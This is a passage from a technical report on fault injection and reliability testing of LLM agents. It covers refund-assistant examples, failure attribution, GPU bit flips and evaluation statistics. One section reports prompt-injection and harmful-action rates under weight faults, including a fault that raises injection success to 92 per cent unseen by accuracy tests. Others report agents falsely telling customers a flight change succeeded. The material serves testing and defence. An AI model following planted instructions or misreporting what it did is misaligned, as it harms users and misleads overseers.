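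Changing the model rescued between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent of failures, while switching to the flat arrangement rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent on the same set of faulted runs.

### One wrong date in two designs

Suppose the shop splits its refund work among three agents. A records agent summarises the order, a claims agent applies the policy, and a letter agent replies to the customer. For the broken kettle, the records agent writes "delivered 20 days ago", and the engineers change 20 to 40 on the way.

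In a linear chain, the error spreads like this:

1. The claims agent compares 40 days with the 30-day limit and rejects the claim.
2. The letter agent tells the customer that the claim came too late.

Both agents handled their input correctly. The harness has no payment to check, so the customer has to notice the mistake.

Now add a reviewing agent that can look up orders and return work:

1. The claims agent rejects the claim, as before.
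2. The reviewer looks up order 4417, finds a delivery date 20 days ago, and sends the decision back with the discrepancy.
3. The claims agent asks for a new summary, which arrives intact, and approves $48.
4. The reviewer confirms the decision, and the letter goes out.

The loop can recover from the error because the reviewer gets the date without relying on the corrupted message and the claims agent gets a second attempt. If the reviewer read only the summary, the 40 days would match the claims agent's decision, and the reviewer would approve the rejection.

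Zhou and colleagues observed something similar in tasks on a shop's administration site, which agents query repeatedly. After one tool result was lost, 82 of 110 runs in the sequential and hierarchical arrangements received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the fault occurred after the agents had finished querying, none of the 110 runs made another tool call, and all of them failed.

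A loop is less effective against a fault that keeps coming back. Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer misses a wrong date 20 per cent of the time and that each miss is independent. If the fault corrupts every new summary, the chance that one gets through rises from 20 per cent in one round to 49 per cent within three (1 − 0.8³). The harness should pass a case to staff after a few disagreements instead of letting the agents argue until one version is accepted.

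### What a checksum can't check

Engineers of distributed systems have dealt with unreliable messages for decades, and agent developers can reuse much of their work. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. The receiver computes it again, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect duplicates and gaps, and the sender can resend lost messages.

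These protections mostly worked in the network tests by Zhou and colleagues. In their records, corrupting packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text, and duplicate packets didn't become duplicate messages. Duplicate messages did appear when the application itself retried a request, as in the refund assistant's double payment.

But a checksum only detects changes made to a message after it was sent. An attached checksum would catch the engineers' alteration in the kettle example, but if the records agent misread the order and wrote "40 days" itself, the checksum would still match.

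Zhou and colleagues found that resending corrupted evidence didn't help either, because the new copy contained the same error, whereas fetching the evidence again could remove it. In one test of the sequential arrangement, checking the evidence and fetching it again raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 18 out of 18. When the fault also affected the newly fetched evidence, no runs succeeded.

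They connect this to the end-to-end principle, which Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in 1984. Under this principle, correct delivery at lower levels doesn't establish that the application has what it needs. In a file transfer, the application can compare the copy with the original file. A message such as "the customer's complaint seems genuine" has no original to compare it with, so the receiver would need separate evidence about the customer.

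### Finding the faulty step afterwards

In the linear chain, the failure becomes visible in the letter, but its cause is two messages earlier. Developers would like to use a model to identify the faulty step from the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the exact step 14.2 per cent.

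The labels in such a test are open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done. When engineers inject a fault, they know the step because they chose it.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses fault injection to build a collection of 12,326 labelled failures. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects one error, and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs in which the injection turned success into failure. Such a failure is good evidence that the step mattered, but agents vary between runs, so if an agent often fails anyway, the injected error would not be the cause of some labelled failures. *AgenTracer* also uses injection and replay, to train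 a small model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet at finding faults in the 2025 logs.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested three models on 311 text-game runs from Who&When Pro, each 30 steps long. GPT-4.1 named the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 and o3 in 56.3. These scores are much higher than the 14.2 per cent on the other collection, but the two collections differ in their tasks and in how the failures arose.

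Xu and Gao also found that injection leaves traces. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 runs. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, an unintended result of how the software resumed the run. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per cent, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning. Models without that training lost at most 9 points.

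A second benchmark mixes injected and natural failures. On it, a classifier that saw only the current step was right on 65.7 per cent of the injected failures and 20.0 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1 per cent of the injected failures and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. Diagnostic models trained on injected faults should therefore be tested on natural ones, such as the 1,140 hand-labelled failures in *LongRCA Bench*.

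A fault-free run can also help with diagnosis. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) asked models to diagnose faults from the unlabeled records of 275 runs, most with one of ten faults and some with none. The models had low accuracy in identifying both the type of fault and its location, but comparing a run with its fault-free counterpart helped for some faults.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) use no labels in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent many times from successive points in a failed run and measured how often it still succeeded. The decisive step is the one where the success rate drops most. Four judge models each assessed 47 failed runs, and only seven of their 188 answers named the decisive step. Two of the judges, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

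These results are far worse than those on injected errors, probably in part because many natural failures have no single step where the run clearly went wrong. About two thirds of the judges' labels came from runs in which the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. Some labelled steps may also be real mistakes that the agent would usually have recovered from.

The distinction matters to a developer who wants to restart a failing run. In an offline analysis, expected success rose from 0.44 to 0.57 when runs restarted at the point the measurements indicated, but fell slightly when they restarted at the point a judge had labeled. The measurements required an average of 331 restarts per failed run, and Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs. The shop would need a test copy of its order and payment systems to use this method, because each restart on the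 live systems could pay the customer again.

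## Flipping bits in the model's weights

The faults in the previous sections all reached the agent as text, in a tool's reply, a document or a message. Hardware fault-injection campaigns under ISO 26262 introduce faults in the chip itself. Researchers can similarly test an agent by flipping a few bits in the memory that holds its language model, then letting it continue its task.

### Flipped bits and error-correcting memory

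A model's weights are billions of numbers, which a graphics processor (GPU) stores in memory as bits. Radiation, unstable voltage or ageing parts can turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because it corrupts the data without damaging the chip. Reloading the weights corrects the error, but until then the model keeps calculating with the wrong number.

Large GPUs guard against soft errors with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits beside the data. The usual code corrects one flipped bit in a block. It can detect two but not correct them, so the GPU raises an error and ends the program (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors*). Three or more flips can go undetected. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, from NVIDIA's research group, reports that multi-bit errors are becoming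 relatively more common and that the usual code leaves some risk of silent corruption.

Two-bit errors are rare, but their frequency varies widely between sites. Zhu, Sun and colleagues studied logs from 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers. On one, Delta, 849 GPUs had two incidents in about 7.3 million GPU-hours. The error rate on another, Polaris, was more than 2,500 times as high. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found that GPU memory on Delta was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware.

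Researchers usually flip two bits in a weight because ECC would correct a single flipped bit, as Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*. But when ECC is working normally, a two-bit error would end the program before the model could use the weight, so these experiments are most relevant to hardware without ECC and to errors that ECC doesn't catch.

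### The single-point fault metric

Engineers following Part 5 of ISO 26262 calculate how much of a chip's failure rate its design leaves uncovered. They measure failure rates in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours. *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (Gursoy, Jenihhin and colleagues, 2019) defines safe faults as those certain not to produce any failure. A bit flip in memory that no function ever reads would be a safe fault. Other faults need a safety mechanism such as ECC, whose diagnostic coverage is the percentage of a part's faults that it detects and controls.

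In Compliance's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) gives an example from electric power steering. The chip that drives the motor fails at a rate of 28 FIT, and a check on the motor current covers 90 per cent of those failures. The other 2.8 FIT are residual faults. A dangerous fault with no safety mechanism at all is a single-point fault. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of online notes, gives the formula for the single-point fault metric (SPFM):

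SPFM = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate for safety-related hardware

The ASIL D target is at least 99 per cent. Suppose a chip has a total rate of 500 FIT, of which 100 FIT are safe faults. ECC and other mechanisms cover 99 per cent of the 400 FIT that would otherwise be dangerous, leaving 4 FIT. The metric is 1 − 4/500, or 99.2 per cent, so the chip meets the target. With only 95 per cent coverage, 20 FIT would remain and the metric would fall to 96 per cent.

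The result is just as sensitive to the "safe" label. If a tenth of the faults labelled safe were actually dangerous and uncovered, the remainder would be 14 FIT and the metric 97.2 per cent. The 14 FIT would also exceed a separate ASIL D limit, which In Compliance gives as fewer than 10 FIT of hazardous failures from random hardware causes. For scale, the two incidents on Delta work out at about 270 FIT per GPU.

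Engineers measure the metric on a real design by injecting one fault at a time and checking whether a safety-related function fails, as Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes. The difficulty with a language model is deciding what counts as a failure.

### What one flip does to a language model

Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, a group called the exponent sets the magnitude, and the rest supply the digits. Sun and colleagues point out that flipping the top exponent bit in the bfloat16 format turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Float16 has a shorter exponent, so the same flip gives 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of a float16 weight changes 0.5 to about 0.5005, which will rarely matter.

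A fault in a weight usually does more harm than a fault in a single calculation. Sun and colleagues traced how each spreads and found that a faulty weight corrupted a whole column of the layer's output and then everything in the next layer. A faulty calculation affected one row, and a later step that rescales the values removed most of the damage.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, built a tool called LLMFI to control exactly where and when a flip occurs. They tested three models on 13 tasks and split the model's work into three phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and stores its context. It then produces the first token (a word or part of a word), and in the decode phase it writes the rest. These are the accuracies of Microsoft's Phi model, in per cent, with one flipped bit:

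| Phase of the fault | Yes/no questions, calculation fault | Yes/no questions, weight fault | Programming, calculation fault | Programming, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 84.00 | 84.00 | 54.27 | 54.27 |
| Prefill | 82.71 | 81.67 | 52.44 | 50.61 |
| First token | 79.35 | 83.11 | 50.00 | 49.39 |
| Decode | 84.00 | 84.00 | 53.82 | 53.42 |

A fault in the decode phase cannot change the answer to a yes/no question, because the first token already gives it, but it can still spoil a program, which takes many tokens to write. Some tokens also matter more than others. When Huang and colleagues injected faults throughout the answer to one maths problem, accuracy stayed near 100 per cent at most steps but fell by up to 10 per cent at two. They suspect that such steps produce numbers or turning points in the reasoning.

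The position of the bit mattered more than the phase. On the yes/no questions, flipping the top exponent bit of a calculated value cut Phi's accuracy to 62.79 per cent, while flips in other positions left it at 80.46 per cent or higher. Layer depth had a smaller effect. On a set of science questions, accuracy was between 81.26 and 82.21 per cent for faults in the first 29 of Phi's 32 layers, and about 80 per cent for faults in the last three, where few or no later layers remain to partly correct the error. Two flips in the same weight were only slightly worse than one, with average accuracy across the 13 tasks of 61.92 per cent for two flips and 63.97 per cent for one.

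Other studies disagree about which part of a model is most vulnerable. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the GPU's instructions and found that the step that chooses the output token was the most vulnerable. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the weights and found that the attention and feed-forward parts, which do most of the processing inside each layer, were the most sensitive. The studies used different models and fault models, so a team should be wary of protecting only the parts that one study identifies.

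Wen and colleagues also found that the kind of failure changes with the number of flips. At low error rates, most bad answers were fluent but illogical, and at high rates the models produced nonsense. In programming tasks, the change was abrupt and occurred above a rate of one flip per billion bits. At that rate, a model with eight billion 16-bit weights would have about 128 flipped bits.

A single fault can still make a model produce nonsense if it hits a high bit. Sun and colleagues tested two-bit weight faults on school maths problems and found repeated or meaningless text in 13.28 per cent of outputs. Flips in the highest two bits caused most of it. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight have a 12.5 per cent chance of including the top exponent bit, which may explain much of that figure.

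### Agents with one corrupted weight

These experiments examine only the model's output, whereas an agent acts on that output, receives the result and calls the model again. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, followed faults through whole agent runs. For each faulted run, they chose one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left them flipped until the run ended. They injected no faults into the tools or the harness.

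The study used 218 tasks from three benchmarks. HomeBench has a model turn requests into commands for a smart home. AgentDojo gives an agent tools and hides hostile instructions in the material it reads. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in scenarios where it can choose a harmful action. Each task had 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulted ones, totaling 6,814 runs on three open models.

On HomeBench, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell only from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent, but its average output rose by 51.3 per cent, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. The table shows results for all three models as percentages, with arrows pointing from clean to faulted results. The last row comes from Agentic Misalignment and the others from AgentDojo.

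| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition of one token | 11.3 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Recovery from endless repetition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malformed tool calls | 11.0 | 61.4 | 2.3 |
| Recovery from malformed calls | 24.4 | 25.9 | 3.3 |
| User's task completed | 56.0 → 52.3 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 32.0 → 28.4 |
| Hidden instruction followed | 32.7 → 32.5 | 2.6 → 3.0 | 51.3 → 49.7 |
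| Harmful action taken | 33.3 → 42.2 | 5.6 → 3.4 | 5.6 → 4.5 |

Agents recovered from a malformed tool call in two ways. Some saw that the change they wanted had not happened and issued a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's required format and rewrote it. Each of these recoveries would have counted as a failure in a test that ended at the first output.

Some of those malformed calls may have nothing to do with the injected faults. The paper gives no malformed-call rate for clean runs, and Qwen3.8 completed more tasks with faults than without them, despite a very high malformed-call rate of 61.4 per cent. The paper describes this rate in one place as a share of runs and in another as a share of tool calls. The second description fits better. If 61.4 per cent of runs had contained a malformed call and only 25.9 per cent of those had succeeded, at most 54.5 per cent of all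 runs could have succeeded, but the reported figure is 57.0 per cent.

No agent recovered from endless repetition, partly because the AgentDojo harness treats a turn without a valid action as no progress and ends the run. A harness could instead stop the output when a token keeps repeating, reload the weights from disk and try again. Reloading would be essential because a retry with the same corrupted weight could easily repeat the failure.

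Rubey and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to recovery, but their figures suggest that most of them came from failures. Runs with endless repetition accounted for 96.0 per cent of the additional tokens across the three benchmarks. HomeBench, where output rose most, allows only one turn, so the model has no later step in which to recover. Median output rose much less than the average, by 3.8 to 16.6 per cent depending on the benchmark. Limiting repetition would therefore remove most of the extra tokens.

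A few faults left the agent fluent but made it issue well-formed commands that were wrong. Examples include a misread number, an unjustified change to a transaction and a report sent to the wrong person. Such faults are silent to the component that receives the command. Rubey and colleagues do not say how often they happened and leave that question to later work.

The faults made harmful actions more common in Qwen3.6 and slightly less common in the other two models, and they barely changed how often agents followed hidden instructions. But averages can hide the effect of a single bad fault. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had led Qwen3.6 to follow a hidden instruction and replayed it on all the AgentDojo samples. The attack success rate rose from 31.0 to 43.0 per cent overall, and from 57.0 to 92.0 per cent on tasks in the messaging service Slack. The agent completed slightly more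 of its ordinary tasks than before, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. They chose this fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

They also call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. Qwen3.8's six-point improvement is probably such variation, since a random fault is unlikely to make a model better at its job. Qwen3.6's harmful actions rose by nine points, only three more than that, so variation may also explain some of the rise.

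### Why one coverage figure is not enough

ISO 26262's metric requires engineers to sort faults into safe, controlled and dangerous, but studies of language models disagree about which faults are harmless. Chai and colleagues count any change to a single output token as silent corruption, and by that measure 21.7 per cent of single faults either changed the output or crashed the program. For multiple-choice and maths questions, Sun and colleagues count only a wrong final answer. A flip that changes "the total is 48" to "it comes to 48" is therefore silent corruption by Chai and colleagues' definition but harmless by Sun and colleagues'.

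In an agent, the class also depends on what the harness does next. The table shows how the refund assistant might respond if the correct refund is $48.

| Effect of the fault | Model tested alone | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed refund command | Wrong output | Harness rejects it and the model may correct it |
| One token repeated endlessly | Wrong output | Controlled if the harness limits the output and calls staff |
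| Refund of $84 | Wrong output | Harness rule against refunds above the item price stops it |
| Refund of $38 | Wrong output | Customer loses $10 unless the checking model notices |
| GPU detects the error and ends the program | Detected | Possible second payment if the harness restarts a task that has already paid |

The last row shows that an agent can also make a fault worse. A chip engineer would count the error as detected, and it is often safe for a machine to stop, but stopping halfway through a refund is safe only if the harness has a record of the payment.

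If the shop used one copy of a model as both planner and checker, a single corrupted weight could lead the planner to propose a wrong refund and the checker to approve it, which would be a common-cause failure. Running separate copies on separate GPUs would avoid this, even if the copies were otherwise identical.

Measured coverage varies even without an agent. Huang and colleagues used checksums to protect selected calculations, about 31 per cent of the matrix arithmetic. This prevented 90.31 per cent of the accuracy loss for Phi on maths problems and 80.04 per cent for Google's Gemma on programming. These percentages measure lost accuracy rather than failure rates, so a team could not use them directly in the ISO formula.

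Conventional chips have a milder version of the same problem. Texas Instruments lets customers mark which of a chip's pins and functions are related to safety and which diagnostics they use, then calculates the metrics from those choices. An engineer can usually trace which functions depend on a pin, but a weight in a language model may contribute to every task the model performs, so nobody can tell from the design that a weight is irrelevant to refunds.

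The share of two-bit errors that ECC detects is the part of a chip's figure that remains valid, because it depends on the memory and the error-correcting code, not on the program running. The share of the remaining errors that are harmless has to be measured by testing the whole agent on its own tasks, and changing the harness can alter it even if the chip and model stay the same.

A team that rents its model from a vendor cannot flip bits in the weights. It can instead replace the model's output with the symptoms seen in these experiments, such as a repeated token, a malformed command or a wrong amount, and record which ones the harness stops. To estimate a failure rate from those results, the team would also need to know how often hardware faults produce each symptom, which only the vendor can measure.

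## What a fault injection run proves

A fault injection campaign usually compares each faulted run with a golden run of the same task. Winter, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs*, describe the usual rule, which treats any deviation as an effect of the fault. The rule works for deterministic programs, but an agent can act differently on the same input, so a difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the fault.

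### Clean runs that differ

Ordinary programs have this problem too when they do several things at once. In an example from Winter and colleagues, four threads each add a piece of work to a queue, and the order doesn't matter. One clean run leaves the queue as 0, 1, 2, 3 and another as 3, 2, 1, 0, so a comparison reports an error although neither run contained a fault. Winter and colleagues therefore replace the golden run with rules that software infers from many clean runs, such as "after the program adds piece 0, the queue contains piece 0". In tests on six programs, such rules caught 10 to 97 per cent of injected faults, depending on the program and the type of fault.

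Agents vary far more from run to run than a queue does. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks, with three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, making 60,000 runs in total. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, but setting it to 0 didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way a server groups requests can still change the output. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then tried different solutions.

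An agent also chooses what to look at next, so an early difference between runs can determine whether it ever calls the faulty tool or opens the record that would expose the fault.

Suppose the refund assistant pays the right amount in 90 per cent of clean runs, and the engineers inject a fault that has no effect. If they compare one clean run with one faulted run, there is still a 9 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the clean run will succeed and the faulted run will fail, which looks like damage from the fault. If the fault cuts the success rate to 60 per cent, the chance of that result is still only 36 per cent (0.9 × 0.4).

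*CausalOdyssey* (2026) gives a real example of the first mistake. Its pipeline ranks possible rare diseases for a patient, and the researchers removed one agent at a time to see what each contributed. These agents all ran after the ranking was complete, so they could not have changed it. The score still moved by up to 2.4 points on 624 patients, because each new run called the ranking model again. A reader who didn't know this might have concluded that the agent that writes the explanation was making the diagnoses worse. A team can measure this background variation by running the clean condition twice, or by running it with an injector that changes nothing, as Iannillo and colleagues did with their proxy.

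### Pairing clean and faulted runs

If a campaign injects faults into one set of tasks and uses another set as its clean reference, the difference in results may only reflect a difference in task difficulty. A paired design avoids this by running every task with and without injected faults on the same model.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compares 1,085 such pairs from seven models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools. In the faulted run, the injector changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent had already written the call, so it could notice the problem only from the tool's reply.

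The error rate rose from 52.4 per cent in clean runs to 74.5 per cent in faulted ones. Only the pairs in which the two runs disagree affect the difference:

difference = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs that went wrong only with the fault, c is the number that went wrong only without it, and n is the number of pairs. With b = 286 and c = 47, the difference is 239/1,085, or 22.0 percentage points. If the fault had no effect, b and c would be about equal. The 47 pairs in which the clean run failed and the faulted run succeeded show how much agents vary from run to run, even without a fault.

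A simple 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is:

difference ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 22.0 ± 3.0 points. Gurram reports a slightly wider interval, 18.4 to 25.5, which allows for the same task appearing under several models. With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about ±10 points, so a team could say that the fault does harm but not how much.

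Pairing doesn't remove the variation between runs. Each task had one clean and one faulted run, and Gurram notes that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 disagree on about 15 per cent of results. This means only the average over many pairs is informative.

The size of the effect also depends on whether the fault reached the agent. In the 376 pairs where the faulted run made at least one tool call and had none rejected as invalid, the error rate rose by 44.7 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 faulted runs and often invented the result instead, so its rise of only 0.6 points is not evidence that it tolerates faults.

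A result can have a narrow confidence interval and still be wrong if the scoring method is bad. Because the tools were simulators, Gurram could use ordinary code to recompute what each tool should have returned and check the answers against that. When the same pairs were scored by majority verdict of three model judges, the measured effect was only 2.5 points, and with a simple word match the fault appeared to reduce errors by 3.2 points. Both of these methods compared answers with stored texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't contain the answer. The harness and most of the models are dated, so the method is more useful now than the 22-point figure.

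### Succeeding every time

An average success rate may not reveal inconsistency, which matters when each customer gets only one run. The measure pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, while pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best attempt, which a shop can't do with refunds it has already paid.

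To estimate pass^k for one task, a team runs the task m times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, the result is 56/120, or 47 per cent. The team then averages over tasks.

One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. If its chance of success had been 34.4 per cent on every task, it would have solved about 0.5 per cent of them all five times. So it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

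A fault can make an agent less consistent without changing its average success rate. Suppose the refund assistant always handles broken goods correctly but gets late deliveries right only half the time, for an average of 75 per cent. If a fault changes both rates to 75 per cent, the average stays the same, but pass^5 falls from 52 to 24 per cent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes also reporting the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeated runs of the same task.

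Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repetition with two other sources of difficulty in what the paper calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average pass^k over tasks, with wording variation ε and fault level λ

At ε = 0.1, the software replaces words with synonyms, changes date formats and reorders instructions. At 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant details or corrections. The fault level λ sets how often tool calls fail, which is roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the time when λ is 0.2. Code checks the final state, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so the agent can take any route to it. A surface covering both ε and λ can reveal failures that separate tests miss. For example, an agent may cope with a paraphrased request or a timeout but not with both.

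The experiment covered only a small part of that surface. It used 20 tasks, two models that are now old, two agent designs and k = 2, in 1,280 runs. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9 per cent (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1 per cent (141 of 160) at ε = 0.2. The difference is probably not due to chance.

The evidence for Gupta's conclusion that rate limits (refusals after too many requests) do the most harm is much weaker. Each type of fault had 80 runs, and the percentages work out to five failures with rate limits, two with partial replies, one with timeouts and three with a mixture. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

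### A flight change that never happened

Even after repeated paired runs establish that a fault causes errors, engineers might still want to know whether the agent ignored evidence against the false information or never saw any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to distinguish the two cases.

In the main example, a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The injector blocks the change, but the tool still replies "success". The agent can discover the problem by rereading the stored reservation, which is unchanged. One agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and reads the reservation afterwards. Another reads the reservation first and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. The outcome is the same, but only the second agent had evidence against the claim before making it.

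He and colleagues say that a run adopts a fault if the agent treats the false information as true at least once, in a message or an action. Using the information only to check it doesn't count. Counterevidence is an observation that contradicts the false information, and it has to meet five conditions:

- its source is at least as authoritative as the faulty reply;
- it concerns the same reservation or order;
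- it concerns the same request or state, so a reading from before the attempted change doesn't count;
- the injector has not altered it to agree with the false information;
- it is sufficient for the agent to see the contradiction, without knowledge that only the testers have.

They then compare when the counterevidence appeared with when the agent first used the affected fact. This doesn't require a golden run, because the test checks for one specified mistake rather than any difference from a reference. They include only cases where the agent could have obtained the evidence in time through its normal tools.

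The study used 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults, in simulated retail and airline settings. Five models produced 1,191 faulted runs. A model attempted a faulted case only after solving the same task without the fault. The main analysis takes one run for each case and model, which leaves 141 runs for the blocked flight change:

| | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence seen |
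|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All models | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the fault | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the fault in 101 of 141 runs, or 72 per cent. In 84 runs, the agent had not seen evidence against the fault in time, and it adopted the fault in all of them. The evidence came later in 27 of these runs and never appeared in 57. In the other 57 runs, the agent had already seen contrary evidence, and it adopted the fault in 17, or 30 per cent. The 30 per cent figure is the relevant measure of how often agents disregard contrary evidence.

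DeepSeek V4 Pro adopted the fault in all 30 of its runs, but it never reread the reservation, so these runs don't show what it would do with contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. The two models may differ mainly in whether they check. He et al. caution that the comparison between the columns is descriptive, since runs in which an agent checks early may differ in other ways too.

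They ran a more direct test of the effect of checking by removing an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Across four models, the number of runs in which the agent reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and in those 18 the agent did so only after relying on the false reply. Agents adopted the false reply in all 115 runs, up from 76. The fault and the models were the same, so an adoption rate depends on the interface as well as the agent. The refund assistant's harness could remove this dependence by rereading the account after every payment and passing the result to the planning model.

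Another fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound one. Both dates were in the same record, so the contradiction was visible from the start, but the agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs. That result does support a claim that these agents overlook available evidence, at least when they have to work out the contradiction themselves.

Repeating a case could also change what it tested. Three of the models ran each case up to three times, and in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the timing of the evidence changed between runs. To learn how an agent responds to timely evidence, a team therefore has to check each run and count only those that contain such evidence.

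An agent that adopts a fault can also drop it by the end of the run. In 14 of the 17 flight-change runs where the agent adopted the fault despite earlier evidence, it still claimed at the end that the change had gone through. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came later, the agent had stopped claiming this by the end. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a belief and repairing the damage. An agent that no longer believes the flight was changed may not have told the customer, who may already have cancelled a hotel.

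### Automatic judges and the first reliance

Sorting runs this way requires finding the step where the agent first relied on the false information. Three human reviewers did this independently for 120 runs, and a fourth settled disagreements. In 86 runs, all three reviewers found such a step, and they chose the same one in 84.

Automatic judges did much worse. The best was AgentRx, an existing diagnostic tool that He and colleagues adapted by giving it a description of the fault and of what would refute it. It found the exact step in 45 of 88 runs (51 per cent). An ordinary model judge found the step in 49 per cent of runs with the same description and 34 per cent without it. A checker based on rules learned from clean data never found the exact step, but came within one step about half the time.

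The judges were better at deciding whether an agent had adopted the fault at all, but they often confused the presence of a fault with reliance on it. AgentRx wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 30 faulted runs where the agent had not relied on the false information, compared with 8 of 39 clean runs. Testing it only on clean runs would have made it look more reliable than it was.

AgentRx also missed most adoptions when no evidence ever appeared. It recognised only 9 per cent of them, compared with 93 per cent when the evidence came early and 90 per cent when it came late. Runs with no such evidence look normal from beginning to end because nothing in the record contradicts the false reply. They were the largest group of adoptions in the flight-change test, so a team that relied on AgentRx would have missed most of the damage there.

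### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose the refund assistant passes every run of a campaign. The result is still consistent with some failure rate above zero, and the team can calculate how high that rate might be. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

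(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the team needs about 4,700 runs in total, with no other failure.

Several things can make the useful number of runs smaller than it looks:

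- Only runs that test the claim count. In the flight-change test, 57 of 141 runs contained timely evidence. At that rate, a team would need about 7,400 runs to get 3,000 that show how an agent handles such evidence.
- Repeating one task is not the same as testing many. After 3,000 clean runs of the broken kettle request, the team knows a lot about that request and little about the next customer's.
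- A judge that misses failures weakens the bound. If it catches a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(r × n). With r at 9 per cent, as for AgentRx when no evidence appeared, 3,000 runs without an alarm show only that the failure rate is below about 1.1 per cent.
- As with the occurrence scores in the FMEA table, a change of model usually starts the count again.

### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

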